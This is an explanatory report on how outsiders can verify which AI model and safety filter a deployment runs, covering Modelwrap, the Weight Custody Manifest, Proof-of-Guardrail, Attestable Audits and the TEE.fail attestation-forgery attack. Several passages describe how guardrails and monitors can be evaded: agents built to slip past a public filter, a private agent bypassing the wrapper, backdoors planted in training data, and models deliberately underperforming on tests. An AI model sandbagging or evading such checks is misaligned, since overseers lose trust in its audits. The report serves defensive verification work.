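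The programming language Go is good evidence that software can be rebuilt exactly. Its developers removed ten causes of variation, and since August 2023 its *toolchain* (the compiler and related programs) has come out identical on any computer. Andrew Ayer, working independently, has checked more than 2,672 toolchain builds, and every one matched, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). An AI runtime is likely to be harder to check this way, because on Nvidia's graphics processors it usually relies on Nvidia's closed libraries, which outsiders cannot rebuild.

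A vendor may also want to keep the filter's source secret. A build system called Kettle, which Reproducible Builds described in its May 2026 report, compiles software inside a TEE. The hardware then signs a record of the source version, the tools and the hash of the result. Nobody has to repeat the build, and the machine's operator never sees the source. But a checker has to trust the chip maker, whereas an ordinary rebuild needs no special hardware.

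To check a model's weights by rebuilding them, an outsider would have to repeat the training. They would need the training data, which vendors of commercial models rarely publish, as well as the exact order of the data and every random choice made during training. Repeating the training of a large model would also cost about as much as training it the first time.

Even someone with all of this would probably get a different file, because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the order of the steps affects the rounding. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and add them in an order that can vary between chip models, and sometimes between runs on the same chip. Each training step builds on the previous one, so tiny differences spread through the weights.

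Researchers have overcome the rounding problem at small scale. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*) repeated training runs exactly across three types of Nvidia processor. They calculated at higher precision than the final weights needed, rounded the intermediate results, and had the trainer send its rounding decisions to the auditor. Their models were an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The Llama model that did worst in Kadadekar's precision tests is several times larger than this GPT-2 but still small by current standards.

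Repeating a training run exactly would prove that particular data and code had produced the weights. An inspector would learn less from this than from a software rebuild, because she could not read billions of words of training text the way a programmer reads source code. If someone had planted examples in the data to create a backdoor, the second run would recreate the backdoor, just as rebuilding xz would have recreated the one in that software.

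### From the published file to the device

A matching build shows that a published binary corresponds to its source, but it doesn't show what a given machine has loaded, which is the second of the inspector's four questions. The Tor Project wrote in 2013 that nobody can verify the code on a running system without help from the operating system and a separate processor. Perry and colleagues assume that the user's operating system is not compromised, though they add that this assumption is probably false in general.

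Signal's procedure comes closest to checking what a device runs, because the user compares files taken from the phone. According to its instructions, a match means the device "is running exactly the same code" as the public source. That claim is too strong, because the phone's own software supplies the files, and that software is no more trustworthy than the software on the hospital's box. Apple's Private Cloud Compute addresses this problem by combining published builds with hardware attestation from the servers that run them.

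## Modelwrap and the Weight Custody Manifest: tying weights to a server

A TEE measures a machine at start-up, so its measurement doesn't cover the weights that an AI server reads from disk later. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models in TEEs and sells access to them, built a tool called Modelwrap to solve this problem.

Tinfoil starts from the problem that customers can name a model in a request but can't tell what answers it. The provider might allow only shorter inputs when traffic is heavy, or serve a compressed copy of the model. A compressed copy may have weaker refusals, as some did in Kadadekar's tests.

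Modelwrap includes a hash of the whole model in the software that the hardware measures, along with a program that blocks any data that doesn't match the hash. The hardware still measures only once, at the start, but that measurement now covers the hash and the program that checks everything the machine reads later. Shiina and colleagues' loader checks the files once, before the model starts, whereas Modelwrap checks each piece of the model as the machine reads it.

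### From a model's name to a measurement

1. Modelwrap downloads a model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, at one fixed *commit*, a saved state of the files with its own identifier. It compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums and arranges the folders in a standard way.
2. It packs the files into a read-only disk image. They normally include the tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights.
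3. It cuts the image into small blocks, hashes each one, and then hashes the hashes until a single *root hash* is left. In the example in Tinfoil's *Model weights*, the root hash for Google's Gemma 4 31B begins 0900ca6b.
4. The root hash goes into a configuration file, and the hash of that file goes into the settings that the machine passes to its operating-system kernel at start-up. As Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* explains, the hardware measures those settings.
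5. When the inference program reads the model from disk, a part of the Linux kernel called *dm-verity* checks every block against the root hash.

The measurement therefore fixes the settings, which fix the configuration file, which fixes the model. If Tinfoil changed one weight, the root hash would change, and so would the measurement that customers see.

Besides covering the model, the configuration file identifies the inference software by hash and lists its startup options. If an operator told the server to compress the weights after reading them, that instruction would appear in the measured file, though somebody would still have to read the file and recognise what the option does. Modelwrap adds no safety filter, so by itself it can support the "model M" part of the hospital's brochure but not "behind filter F".

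### The hash tree for a 140 GB model

The structure in step 3 is a *hash tree*, or Merkle tree. Tinfoil's example is a model of 140 GB, which is about the size of 70 billion weights at 16 bits each. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the published code, uses blocks of 4,096 bytes, so the model has

140,000,000,000 / 4,096 ≈ 34.2 million blocks.

Each block has a 32-byte SHA-256 hash, and together the hashes take up about 1.09 GB, far too much to put in a machine's start-up settings. Modelwrap therefore packs the hashes into new 4,096-byte blocks, 128 to a block, and hashes those blocks in turn. It repeats this until the hashes fit in one block. The hash of that block is the root hash.

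| Level of the tree | Hashes stored | Blocks they fill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,179,688 | 267,029 |
| 2 | 267,029 | 2,087 |
| 3 | 2,087 | 17 |
| 4 | 17 | 1 |

Together the four levels fill 269,134 blocks, or 1.10 GB. That is 0.79% of the model's size and agrees with the roughly 0.8% that Tinfoil measured. (Tinfoil's blog post explains hash trees with hashes joined in pairs, which is the usual textbook picture. A tree of pairs over this model would need 26 levels and about twice the space.)

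When the inference program reads a block of weights, dm-verity hashes the block and compares the result with the hash stored at level 1. An attacker who altered the block might also have altered that stored hash, so dm-verity hashes the level-1 block and compares the result with the hash stored at level 2. It continues up to the root hash, which the measured configuration supplies. This takes five hashes if dm-verity hasn't already checked part of the path. The tree can sit on the same untrusted disk as the weights, because any change to it would cause a mismatch at or before the root.

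If any bit in a block is wrong, the program gets a read error instead of the block. To get a different block past the check, an attacker would need one with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody has published a practical way to find one.

dm-verity is well tried. Android phones have used it since 2013 to protect the part of their storage that holds the operating system, and a related Linux feature, which the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes, does the same for single files. Tinfoil's contribution was to notice that model weights resemble an operating-system image: they are large, they don't change while in use, and a small alteration can matter. The inference program needs no changes, because the checking happens underneath it. Tinfoil can therefore run the standard version of vLLM, a popular inference program, without maintaining an altered copy that outsiders would have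 to examine separately.

### What the checking costs

Tinfoil timed the packaging of three open models:

| Model | Size | Time to build the image and tree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

Tinfoil has to do this only once for each version of a model, but the checks slow things down every time a server loads the model. On a fast disk, with none of the files already in memory, they made loading take about 80% longer. Once loaded, the model answers at full speed, because the weights are in the graphics processor's memory and dm-verity has nothing left to check. Tinfoil expects loading to get somewhat faster with Linux 6.19, which speeds up reads checked this way by roughly 35%.

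All these figures come from Tinfoil, which sells the service. The storage figure follows from the arithmetic above. The times depend on Tinfoil's machines and disks, but the tool is open source, so others can run their own measurements.

Modelwrap does not protect the weights once they are loaded, because dm-verity checks data only as it is read from disk into memory and would not detect later changes. The weights in memory are protected by the TEE and the graphics processor's own protected mode. Tinfoil's start-up process checks that mode with a tool from Nvidia and stops if the check fails.

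### What a customer can confirm

Outsiders can rebuild Tinfoil's packaging of a model's weights, though they can't rebuild the weights themselves the way they rebuild Tor Browser. To check the packaging, they download the same commit from Hugging Face, run Modelwrap and compare the root hash with the one in Tinfoil's public configuration file. The image for Gemma 4 31B is about 63 GB, so this takes a good connection and some time, but no secret information or special hardware. As with other reproducible builds, the tools have to match, so Modelwrap runs them in a fixed environment with exact version numbers.

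Root hashes can differ even when the weights are the same, because the tool mixes a value derived from the model's name and commit into every hash.

Before sending any text, the customer's software checks the server's attestation report against a reference value that Tinfoil published in a transparency log. The report also contains the public key for the encrypted connection, which shows that the connection ends inside the attested machine and not at a server in front of it.

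This partly addresses the inspector's third question, whether a particular answer passed through M. The answer came from a machine that could read only the approved model from its model disk. The inspector has to infer from the published code that the machine used the model for this answer, because the report does not record the computation itself.

Tinfoil's ordinary service also has an intermediary. The customer's software checks a *router*, which runs in its own TEE, and the router checks the server that holds the model. Tinfoil notes that customers may not be able to reach the model servers directly from every network. The router's measured code fixes which public repository belongs to which model name, so Tinfoil can't quietly point "Gemma" at an unrelated repository. But the router accepts the latest release from each repository, so it would presumably accept one in which Tinfoil had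 compressed Gemma more heavily. The change would leave a permanent entry in the log, and a customer who compared releases would find it, but other customers would see every check succeed.

### Signing model files

A simpler method is to sign the model and let whoever receives it check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for this, which people from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer helped develop. The publisher lists every file in the model with its hash, signs the list and distributes the signature as a separate file. One signature then covers the weights, tokenizer and configuration, so a model that pairs the official weights with an older tokenizer fails the check.

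NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. A user downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, and a free program recomputes the hashes and reports whether they match. IBM's *Signature verification* gives similar instructions for Granite models, though IBM still calls the feature experimental. Publishers who don't want to guard a long-lived key can use Sigstore, a signing service that issues short-lived certificates. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced a version of the signing program built on this service.

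Signing could catch an altered model that Modelwrap would accept. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a pinned hash shows that the bytes haven't changed since someone pinned it, but not that they were right to begin with. Modelwrap checks its downloads against Hugging Face's own checksums, so if an intruder took over a publisher's account there and uploaded an altered model, Modelwrap would package it and every later check would pass. A signature could expose the change if the intruder didn't have the signing key.

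*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says a signature's guarantee runs only from when the producer signs the model to when the user checks it. An insider could alter the model between the end of training and the signing, so CoSAI recommends a first signature as early as possible. Nvidia signs just before publication. The model could also be altered after the user's check, so CoSAI advises checking again immediately before loading it from disk into memory.

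Even a check at that point leaves a gap that concerns Tinfoil. Its servers are virtual machines, and whoever operates the hardware controls the *hypervisor*, the software that runs them. A hostile operator could change the disk after the signature check but before the weights are loaded. dm-verity closes this gap by checking the data as it is read.

Signing was also designed for recipients who want to verify their own downloads and have no reason to fake the result. An inspector who suspects the hospital can't rely on a success message from the hospital's own computer, so Modelwrap ties its check to attestation.

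### Keeping the weights locked until the server proves itself

Modelwrap's public checks depend on open weights. Many vendors would never give a customer a readable copy of a valuable model to run on the customer's own machines. Encrypting the files protects them in transit and on disk, but not while the model runs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that running a model requires direct access to the values of its weights, so the customer's server must eventually hold the key.

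The *Weight Custody Manifest* (WCM) sets conditions for handing over that key. OPAQUE, a company that sells software for TEEs, released it in September 2026 as an open specification that has not yet reached version 1.0. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says that "WCM protects the model from the customer." It addresses a problem that Pogorelec (2026) describes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, which is that the builder has no technical way to enforce the contract once weights leave its data centre. Anthropic described much the same position in its court filings.

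Siddique's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), sets out the procedure. The *builder*, which made the model, and the *custodian*, which runs a service called the *key broker*, both sign a manifest. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the server software allowed to use them.

1. The customer's server has the encrypted weights and asks the broker for the key. The broker replies with a random challenge that it will accept only once.
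2. The server's hardware produces an attestation report containing the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary public key that belongs to this launch. If the manifest demands it, the graphics processor supplies evidence too.
3. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates, the revocation list and the challenge, and looks for the measurement in the manifest.
4. If everything is in order, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the server that produced the report can open it, so a machine that merely passed on another machine's report would gain nothing.

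Tinfoil similarly lets an owner of private weights encrypt the disk image and give the key only to a server that has proved what it runs.

Tying the weights to a server can also protect safeguards from interference by the holder. Suppose the hospital's vendor approves one version of the server software, which includes filter F and fixes its blocking threshold. If a technician removes F or raises the threshold and restarts the server, the measurement changes, so the broker withholds the key and the weights stay unreadable. A contract clause could only forbid the change. The protection is weaker if the threshold is stored in a file that the hardware doesn't measure, because the technician can change it and still get the key.

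It also protects only against the holder. If the builder and the custodian agree to approve a version without F, the broker will release the key to it. An inspector could learn of their approval only by seeing the new manifest, which would carry both signatures.

### A demonstration without a chip

The public example of WCM tests the decision in step 3. It creates a manifest, signs it with keys for a builder and a custodian, and gives the broker a copy. The broker needs its own copy because a customer could otherwise write a manifest, sign it with its own keys and present it as the policy. The example then makes two requests, one with an approved measurement and one with a measurement that represents modified server software.

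In Siddique's run, the broker released the key to the first and refused the second, reporting that the measurement was not on the accepted list. The run used no TEE. The broker and the server were parts of one ordinary Python program, the attestation evidence was synthetic, and the key was a placeholder that unlocked nothing. AAIF lists these limits beside the result, and Siddique writes that the example does not show that hardware keeps the weights confidential.

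OPAQUE also publishes 91 test cases, and its own software passes them all. The tests are stricter than the example, but they also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on graphics processors, which is a large omission for a system meant to protect AI models. Pogorelec reports that a passing run confirms that the code's logic works as written, and that confirming the hardware takes a separate test on the machine a builder plans to use.

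OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real hardware, with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor and with separate AMD and Intel servers on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. So far the only evidence for this is the company's own account. The AMD and Intel tests took place in large data centres, where the customer can't open the case, whereas WCM is meant for machines that customers run themselves. Customers with physical access may be able to tamper with a machine in ways that cloud customers can't, and OPAQUE acknowledges that a broker can't detect a report forged with an extracted key.

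### The renewal rule

WCM makes the server's permission temporary, because the builder would otherwise have little control after releasing the key. The server has to renew this permission at a set interval. If it doesn't, it must stop answering and wipe the key from memory.

The rule suits a data centre but is a poor fit for the hospital's offline box, which can't reach a distant broker to get or renew the key. The parties could bring the box online from time to time and choose a long renewal interval. If the interval is one day, the box stops within a day of losing its connection. A 90-day interval lets it run offline for longer, but if the vendor finds a serious fault in F and withdraws its approval, the box may keep using F for up to 90 days. Any interval also requires a clock that the holder can't set, which AAIF leaves deployers to provide.

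A broker inside the closed network would solve the connection problem, but if the holder runs it, the builder must again trust the holder.

Wiping the key is also hard to confirm. Siddique warns that when the Python software marks a key as expired, the key may still be in the machine's memory. A server that has decrypted the weights also holds the weights, so the rule depends on whether the approved software stops using them.

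Renewal also lets the builder or custodian shut the model down remotely. The Department of War feared that Anthropic had this power over Claude, and under WCM it would be a documented feature. A military customer would probably insist on choosing the custodian or refuse the arrangement.

### Secret weights and approved software

Modelwrap can package private weights as well as public ones. The owner builds the image, and the root hash appears in the attestation report as usual. According to Tinfoil, users can then verify, without seeing the weights, that they get the same model every time.

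Showing that a server runs "the same model every time" doesn't by itself establish which model that is. If the weights are open, a user can trace the root hash back to files that anyone can download and test, but if they are secret, the user has only a number that the owner supplied. If the health ministry's inspector finds the same hash in March and in August, she knows that nobody has swapped the model in between. However, a vendor that delivered a cheaper model on the first day would also pass every later check. She can't tell whether the model is the one the ministry approved unless someone she trusts had the weights at the time of approval and recorded their hash.

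WCM has a similar limit on the software side. An approved measurement means that the builder and custodian recognised the software, but they may not have examined it carefully. Siddique gives the example of a server program with a function for exporting data. If the approved version can send the decrypted weights elsewhere, attestation will still succeed, because it only confirms that the approved version is running. CoSAI similarly says that signatures do not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, although a producer can attach signed claims about test results. In the hospital, a version of F that lets most dangerous requests through would still have a stable measurement and a valid place in the manifest, so the broker would release the key to it just as it would to a version that worked.

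## Proof-of-Guardrail and Attestable Audits: evidence about the safeguard

A server can load the approved copy of filter F and still send some answers without running them through it. F can also wrongly approve an answer it checks. Two research prototypes produce evidence about these failures. Proof-of-Guardrail links a single answer to the filter that checked it, and Attestable Audits links a model to its score on a safety test.

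### A signed report with every answer

An *AI agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as web search, to carry out tasks. Somebody who chats with a stranger's agent on Telegram must trust the developer's claim that a filter checks the agent's answers. The developer could publish the filter's code and then run the agent without it. An outsider could check whether the filter is running by inspecting the whole agent, but the developer may regard the agent's instructions as a trade secret.

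Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose splitting the software into a public *wrapper program* and a private agent. The wrapper contains the filter, which they call a guardrail, and its settings. All of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls must pass through the wrapper. The TEE measures the wrapper at start-up, and the developer then loads the agent into it. Because the TEE doesn't measure the agent, the developer can keep it secret and change it without changing the wrapper's reference value.

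For each answer, the wrapper computes a hash that serves as a *commitment*:

d = Hash(x, r),

where x is the user's message and r is the answer. The TEE signs a report that contains d and the wrapper's measurement.

Suppose the hospital's vendor built its assistant this way, and a pharmacist asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult.

1. The wrapper receives the question, x, and runs the filter on it before passing it to the agent.
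2. The agent drafts an answer, "4 grams". The filter checks the draft, and the wrapper accepts it as r.
3. The wrapper hashes x and r together and asks the TEE for a report containing the result.
4. The TEE signs the report, and the pharmacist receives it with the answer.
5. The pharmacist's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects for the public wrapper. It then hashes the question she typed and the answer on her screen, and compares the result with d.

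If somebody changed the answer to "14 grams" on its way to her, the last comparison would fail. If the vendor had removed the filter, the measurement would not match the expected value. The check still depends on someone having read the wrapper's code, because only the code shows that no answer can reach step 3 without passing the filter.

Tinfoil's attestation report identifies the machine a customer is talking to. Jin and colleagues' report also identifies the answer, so it is stronger evidence on the inspector's third question, whether this particular answer passed through F. It provides this evidence on a cloud server, while VECODI is meant to provide the same kind on a small device.

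Jin and colleagues also put an agent on Telegram, where users can ask for a report in the chat. In their example, a user with $20,000 in savings asks whether to put all of it into a newly launched crypto token. The agent advises against it and supplies a report. The Telegram version computes d from the answer alone, leaving out the question. The omission matters little here because the answer repeats the sum and describes the token. But if the answer were only "4 grams", the report would fit a question about any drug.

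### The trial on Amazon's servers

The prototype ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves, the TEE from Amazon Web Services (AWS). OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generated the answers. Jin and colleagues tried two safeguards: Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter filter model from Meta, and Loki, a program that picks out factual claims and checks them by searching the web.

The team then tampered with the system to test whether a user's check would detect the changes. It detected an altered line of filter code in 10 of 10 trials, an altered byte in the signed report in 100 of 100, and an altered answer in 100 of 100. Hashes and signatures should give this result, so the trials mainly show that the team put the parts together correctly. No trial tested whether an agent could get around the filter from inside the wrapper.

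The TEE made filtering and writing answers take 25 to 38% longer, because of extra encryption and less direct network routing. Llama Guard took 547 milliseconds instead of 421, for example, and GPT-5.1 took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Signing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. Few people chatting with an agent would mind these delays.

The hourly cost rose by a factor of 18.5, from $0.0104 to $0.192 (about $7.50 to $138 a month). An enclave has to keep its whole operating system and all its software in memory, so it needs a bigger server. The baseline was a very small server that could run OpenClaw without an enclave, so a developer who already rents a larger one would see a smaller increase.

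### Parts of the system outside the measurement

The wrapper called Llama Guard through OpenRouter, an outside service that gives access to many companies' models, rather than running it inside the enclave. The wrapper's public code fixes which service it calls and what it sends, and the wrapper can check that the service is genuine. The report therefore proves which call the wrapper made, but not which model answered. The host could run Llama Guard with an outdated template, as some hosts of Llama 3.1 did in *DiFR*, or use a compressed copy. The same gap applies to GPT-5.1, and Jin and colleagues let the user decide whether to trust these services.

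Users also have to trust AWS, which owns the machine, measures the wrapper and signs the report. Jin and colleagues argue that relying on AWS is better than adding a separate auditor, because the developer already relies on AWS to host the agent. That is reasonable for a Telegram bot, but a government that distrusts American cloud companies would gain little from AWS's signature.

The private agent is also a risk because it runs inside the enclave without being measured. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run arbitrary commands, the agent could bypass the filter while the measurement stayed correct. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to text, such as the agent's instructions, and keeping all executable code in the public wrapper.

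### A filter that runs and a filter that works

Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot. It caught 54% of the unsafe items (a *recall* of 0.54), and 59% of the items it flagged were in fact unsafe (a *precision* of 0.59). At those rates, for every 100 unsafe items, it would miss 46 and also flag about 38 safe ones. All 46 missed items could come with a valid report, because the filter did run on them.

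The filter has to be public for the scheme to work, so a dishonest developer can study it and build an agent whose harmful answers get past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users and still presents a valid proof. They write that nobody should yet interpret or advertise the system as "proof of safety". Sahara AI, where most of the team works, says in its announcement *ClawGuard* that the system guarantees "honesty about what is running" but not perfect safety.

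Better filters exist. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 open ones using the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The ToxicChat figures give Llama Guard an F1 of 0.56, or 56 on the 100-point scale below.

| Filter, each with 8 billion parameters | F1 on users' prompts | F1 on models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 73 | 66 |
| PolyGuard | 91 | 84 |
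| YuFeng-XGuard | 88 | 86 |

Of these better filters, PolyGuard still missed 9.6% of the unsafe prompts, and YuFeng-XGuard missed 10.6% of the unsafe answers and flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. When the prompts were in code, YuFeng-XGuard's score on answers fell from 86 to 35.

A filter's score also depends heavily on the test. The smallest Llama Guard 3, with one billion parameters, scored only 48 on the prompts in *TRACE*. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the same filter blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries, but also 6.4% of harmless clinical ones. An inspector who had read only the *TRACE* result would reject the filter for the hospital, but she might approve it if she had read only the medical one. The medical test is closer to the hospital's use, but she would still want to know how the filter treats pharmacists' questions about lethal doses.

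Some safeguards are easier to prove effective because they enforce exact rules. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents an attested test environment for AI agents, based on the "regulatory sandboxes" that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up. A monitor inside the TEE checks each action before the agent takes it. One rule lets the agent call only the tools in an approved plan, in the planned order and with the planned inputs. The monitor enforces this rule by comparing hashes. In the tests, it blocked every deviation and no permitted actions.

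Another rule is that the agent must not disclose personal data in breach of European or American privacy law. This can't be checked with a hash, so the monitor uses a language model as a judge. The judge blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the three agents tested, but only 81.8% of those by the third. It also wrongly blocked between 4% and 10% of lawful disclosures. Proof that the tool rule ran is nearly proof that it worked, provided the plan was sound. But the hospital's F, like the privacy rule, has to judge the meaning of a request, so testing is needed to show how well it works.

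### Attestable Audits: a signed test result

A vendor may not want to give its model weights to a safety auditor, and the auditor may not want to give the vendor the test questions, because the vendor could train on them. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025), the vendor sends the weights and the auditor sends the questions to a TEE, which runs the test and signs the result.

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the enclave, the vendor uploads an encrypted copy and the enclave compresses it. The enclave then signs a record that links the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one. A vendor whose model already fits can skip this step.
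2. **Audit.** The vendor uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and questions. Both first check an attestation report, so they know what software will receive their files. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score. It signs a record linking the model's hash, the test's hash and the score, and publishes the record in a transparency log.
3. **Use.** A new enclave downloads the record from the log. The vendor loads the model, and the enclave stops if the model's hash doesn't match the record. For every answer, the enclave signs a report linking the model's hash, the user's prompt, the answer and the audit score.

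A user can then trace an answer back to the audit. She takes the model hash from the report on the answer, looks in the log for an audit record with the same hash, checks that the auditor's test is one she accepts, and confirms that the scores match. If the vendor had switched to a cheaper model after the audit, the enclave would not have started, and a modified enclave program that skipped the check would have a different measurement.

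With Modelwrap, an inspector who can't see the weights learns from their hash only that the model hasn't changed. With Attestable Audits, she also learns how a model with that hash performed on a known test.

The preparation step lets a vendor audit the compressed copy and deploy the full model. Schnabl and colleagues treat this audit as a valid approximation, but Kadadekar found that compression can weaken a model's refusals. The signed record proves that one model came from the other but doesn't show that they are equally safe. Schnabl and colleagues compared three levels of compression and found toxic answers to 10, 12 and 11 of 500 prompts, but these counts are too small to rule out a real difference. A careful regulator would accept a score only for the exact files that the auditor tested.

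The signature also cannot make the test a good one. Models sometimes underperform deliberately when tested, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge, and a signed score would accurately record that performance. The audit also covers only what the vendor submits. If the hospital's vendor submitted M alone, the inspector would learn nothing about F from the score.

### What the audits cost

Schnabl and colleagues also used AWS's Nitro Enclaves. Their prototype ran Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three tests: multiple-choice questions, summaries and ToxicChat. They repeated the tests outside the enclave and on a graphics processor, where the model ran at 16 bits.

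| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Correct multiple-choice answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of one. By these figures, the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as the same four cores without it, and 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that compares the cost of the four ordinary cores with that of the graphics processor. At these speeds, a 200-token answer takes almost two minutes in the enclave and about one second on the graphics processor.

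Most of the overhead therefore comes from running without a graphics processor, which AWS's enclaves could not use. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics processors that have their own protected mode.

The enclave itself barely slowed the model. Accuracy differed among the first three rows because the model picks its words partly at random, so even an honestly run audit gives a score that is accurate only to within a few points.

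### Audits on graphics processors

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends signed evidence of this kind to graphics processors, using Intel's TEE for servers and an Nvidia H100. The system could run the same Llama model without compressing it. For a safety test, it signs the hashes of the model, tokenizer, test questions and result, and adds evidence from the graphics processor. This lengthened a multiple-choice test of Llama from 7.7 minutes to 7.9. The system can also sign records of training and compression, so a regulator could follow the records from the training data to an answer.

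Producing evidence for a single answer increased the total time from 15 seconds to 43, mainly because the system hashes all 15 GB of the model. A conversation of 50 prompts needed this extra time only once, and took 256 seconds instead of 227.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also point out that a vendor could run the model several times and submit only the most favourable answer, and the evidence for that answer would still be valid. They suggest that the regulator either publish random numbers that soon expire, so that the vendor has to answer promptly, or demand the record of a whole conversation.

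Google has since tried a similar audit with a commercial model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a TEE with an H100. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The aim was to keep the prompts from Google and the weights from AVERI. Trask and colleagues report that the legal agreements and the review of each other's code had become harder than the computing.

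AVERI had to accept several compromises. It could not inspect some of Google's proprietary code. Outsiders also can't rebuild the machine's operating system exactly, because each build needs a private signing key (Tor Browser's Windows installer has a similar limitation). Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to trust the company whose model it was testing. The enclave shut down after the test, so Gemini's users can't use the evidence to check whether they are getting the model AVERI tested. The third step of Attestable Audits is meant to make that check possible.

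### What a regulator learns

| | Proof-of-Guardrail | Attestable Audits |
|---|---|---|
| What the signed evidence links | Wrapper and filter, question, answer | Model, test and score, then each prompt and answer |
| What stays secret | The developer's agent | The weights and the test questions |
| Evidence of quality | None, so the regulator needs separate tests of the filter | The score on the auditor's test |
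| What remains uncertain | Which outside models replied, and whether the filter judged correctly | How the model behaves on requests unlike the test |

The audit would be more useful to the health ministry in deciding whether to approve the assistant, because the ministry needs to know how M performs across many requests. Proof-of-Guardrail would help more with a complaint about one dangerous answer. If the report is valid, F ran and failed to stop the answer, so the ministry should look at F's quality. Without a valid report, someone may have bypassed F.

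The vendor would have to combine the two approaches to support the full claim "model M behind filter F". It could submit M and F for audit as one system, with F's thresholds fixed, and then have the TEE sign each of the system's answers. Neither prototype does this. A good score for the combined system would still be a statistical result, so it could not show a pharmacist that F had judged her particular question correctly.

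### Which parts need a connection

The inspector can check a Proof-of-Guardrail report offline if she has the question, the answer, the expected measurement and the root certificate for Nitro Enclaves. She can download the root certificate from AWS beforehand. According to AWS, the signed document includes the time of signing and a certificate that expires. For an old answer, she therefore has to check whether that certificate was valid when the enclave signed the report.

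The prototype itself needs an internet connection because GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard run elsewhere and Loki searches the web. A version for the hospital's offline box would have to include both the model and the filter. It would also need its own TEE, since the prototype uses one in AWS's cloud.

With Attestable Audits, the vendor and auditor can do the preparation and testing online before delivery. When the enclave that answers users starts, it downloads the audit record. An offline box could presumably carry a saved copy instead, and the inspector could compare it with her own. As with any saved log entry, neither copy would show whether M had since failed a newer test.

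Chantasantitam and colleagues' prototype also depends on a remote Nvidia service to check the graphics processor's evidence, so an inspector without a network connection would need a local way to check it. Their security claims exclude physical attacks on the hardware, which the hospital could attempt because the hardware is in its server room.

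## TEE.fail: forged reports from machines in the holder's hands

Chip makers developed attestation mainly for cloud computing, where a customer rents a machine and wants protection from whoever controls its software, such as an intruder or a dishonest administrator. The customer can usually assume that the machine is in a guarded building. Intel and AMD encrypt a protected system's memory, so someone who removes the memory chips and reads them later should learn nothing. Both companies' threat models explicitly exclude attacks by someone who tampers with the hardware while it runs, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues point out in *Proof of Cloud* (2025).

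The hospital's box is different because the inspector may suspect the hospital itself, which owns the room, has the key to the server case and can spend months alone with the machine. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone in that position could cheaply forge the evidence she relies on.

### Attestation keys for under $1,000

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company, describe an attack of the same name. They report that they took attestation keys from Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000 second-hand. The servers had Intel's highest status, "UpToDate", so they weren't missing any security updates. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs had often dismissed physical attacks as something for well-funded laboratories.

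Someone who has such a key can sign a report with any contents. An employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain network on TEEs, reviewed the attack in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* and wrote that it took about 15 minutes. One of the forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. An inspector would have rejected that report after comparing its measurements with the reference values. But reference values are usually public, so a forger can copy the right ones.

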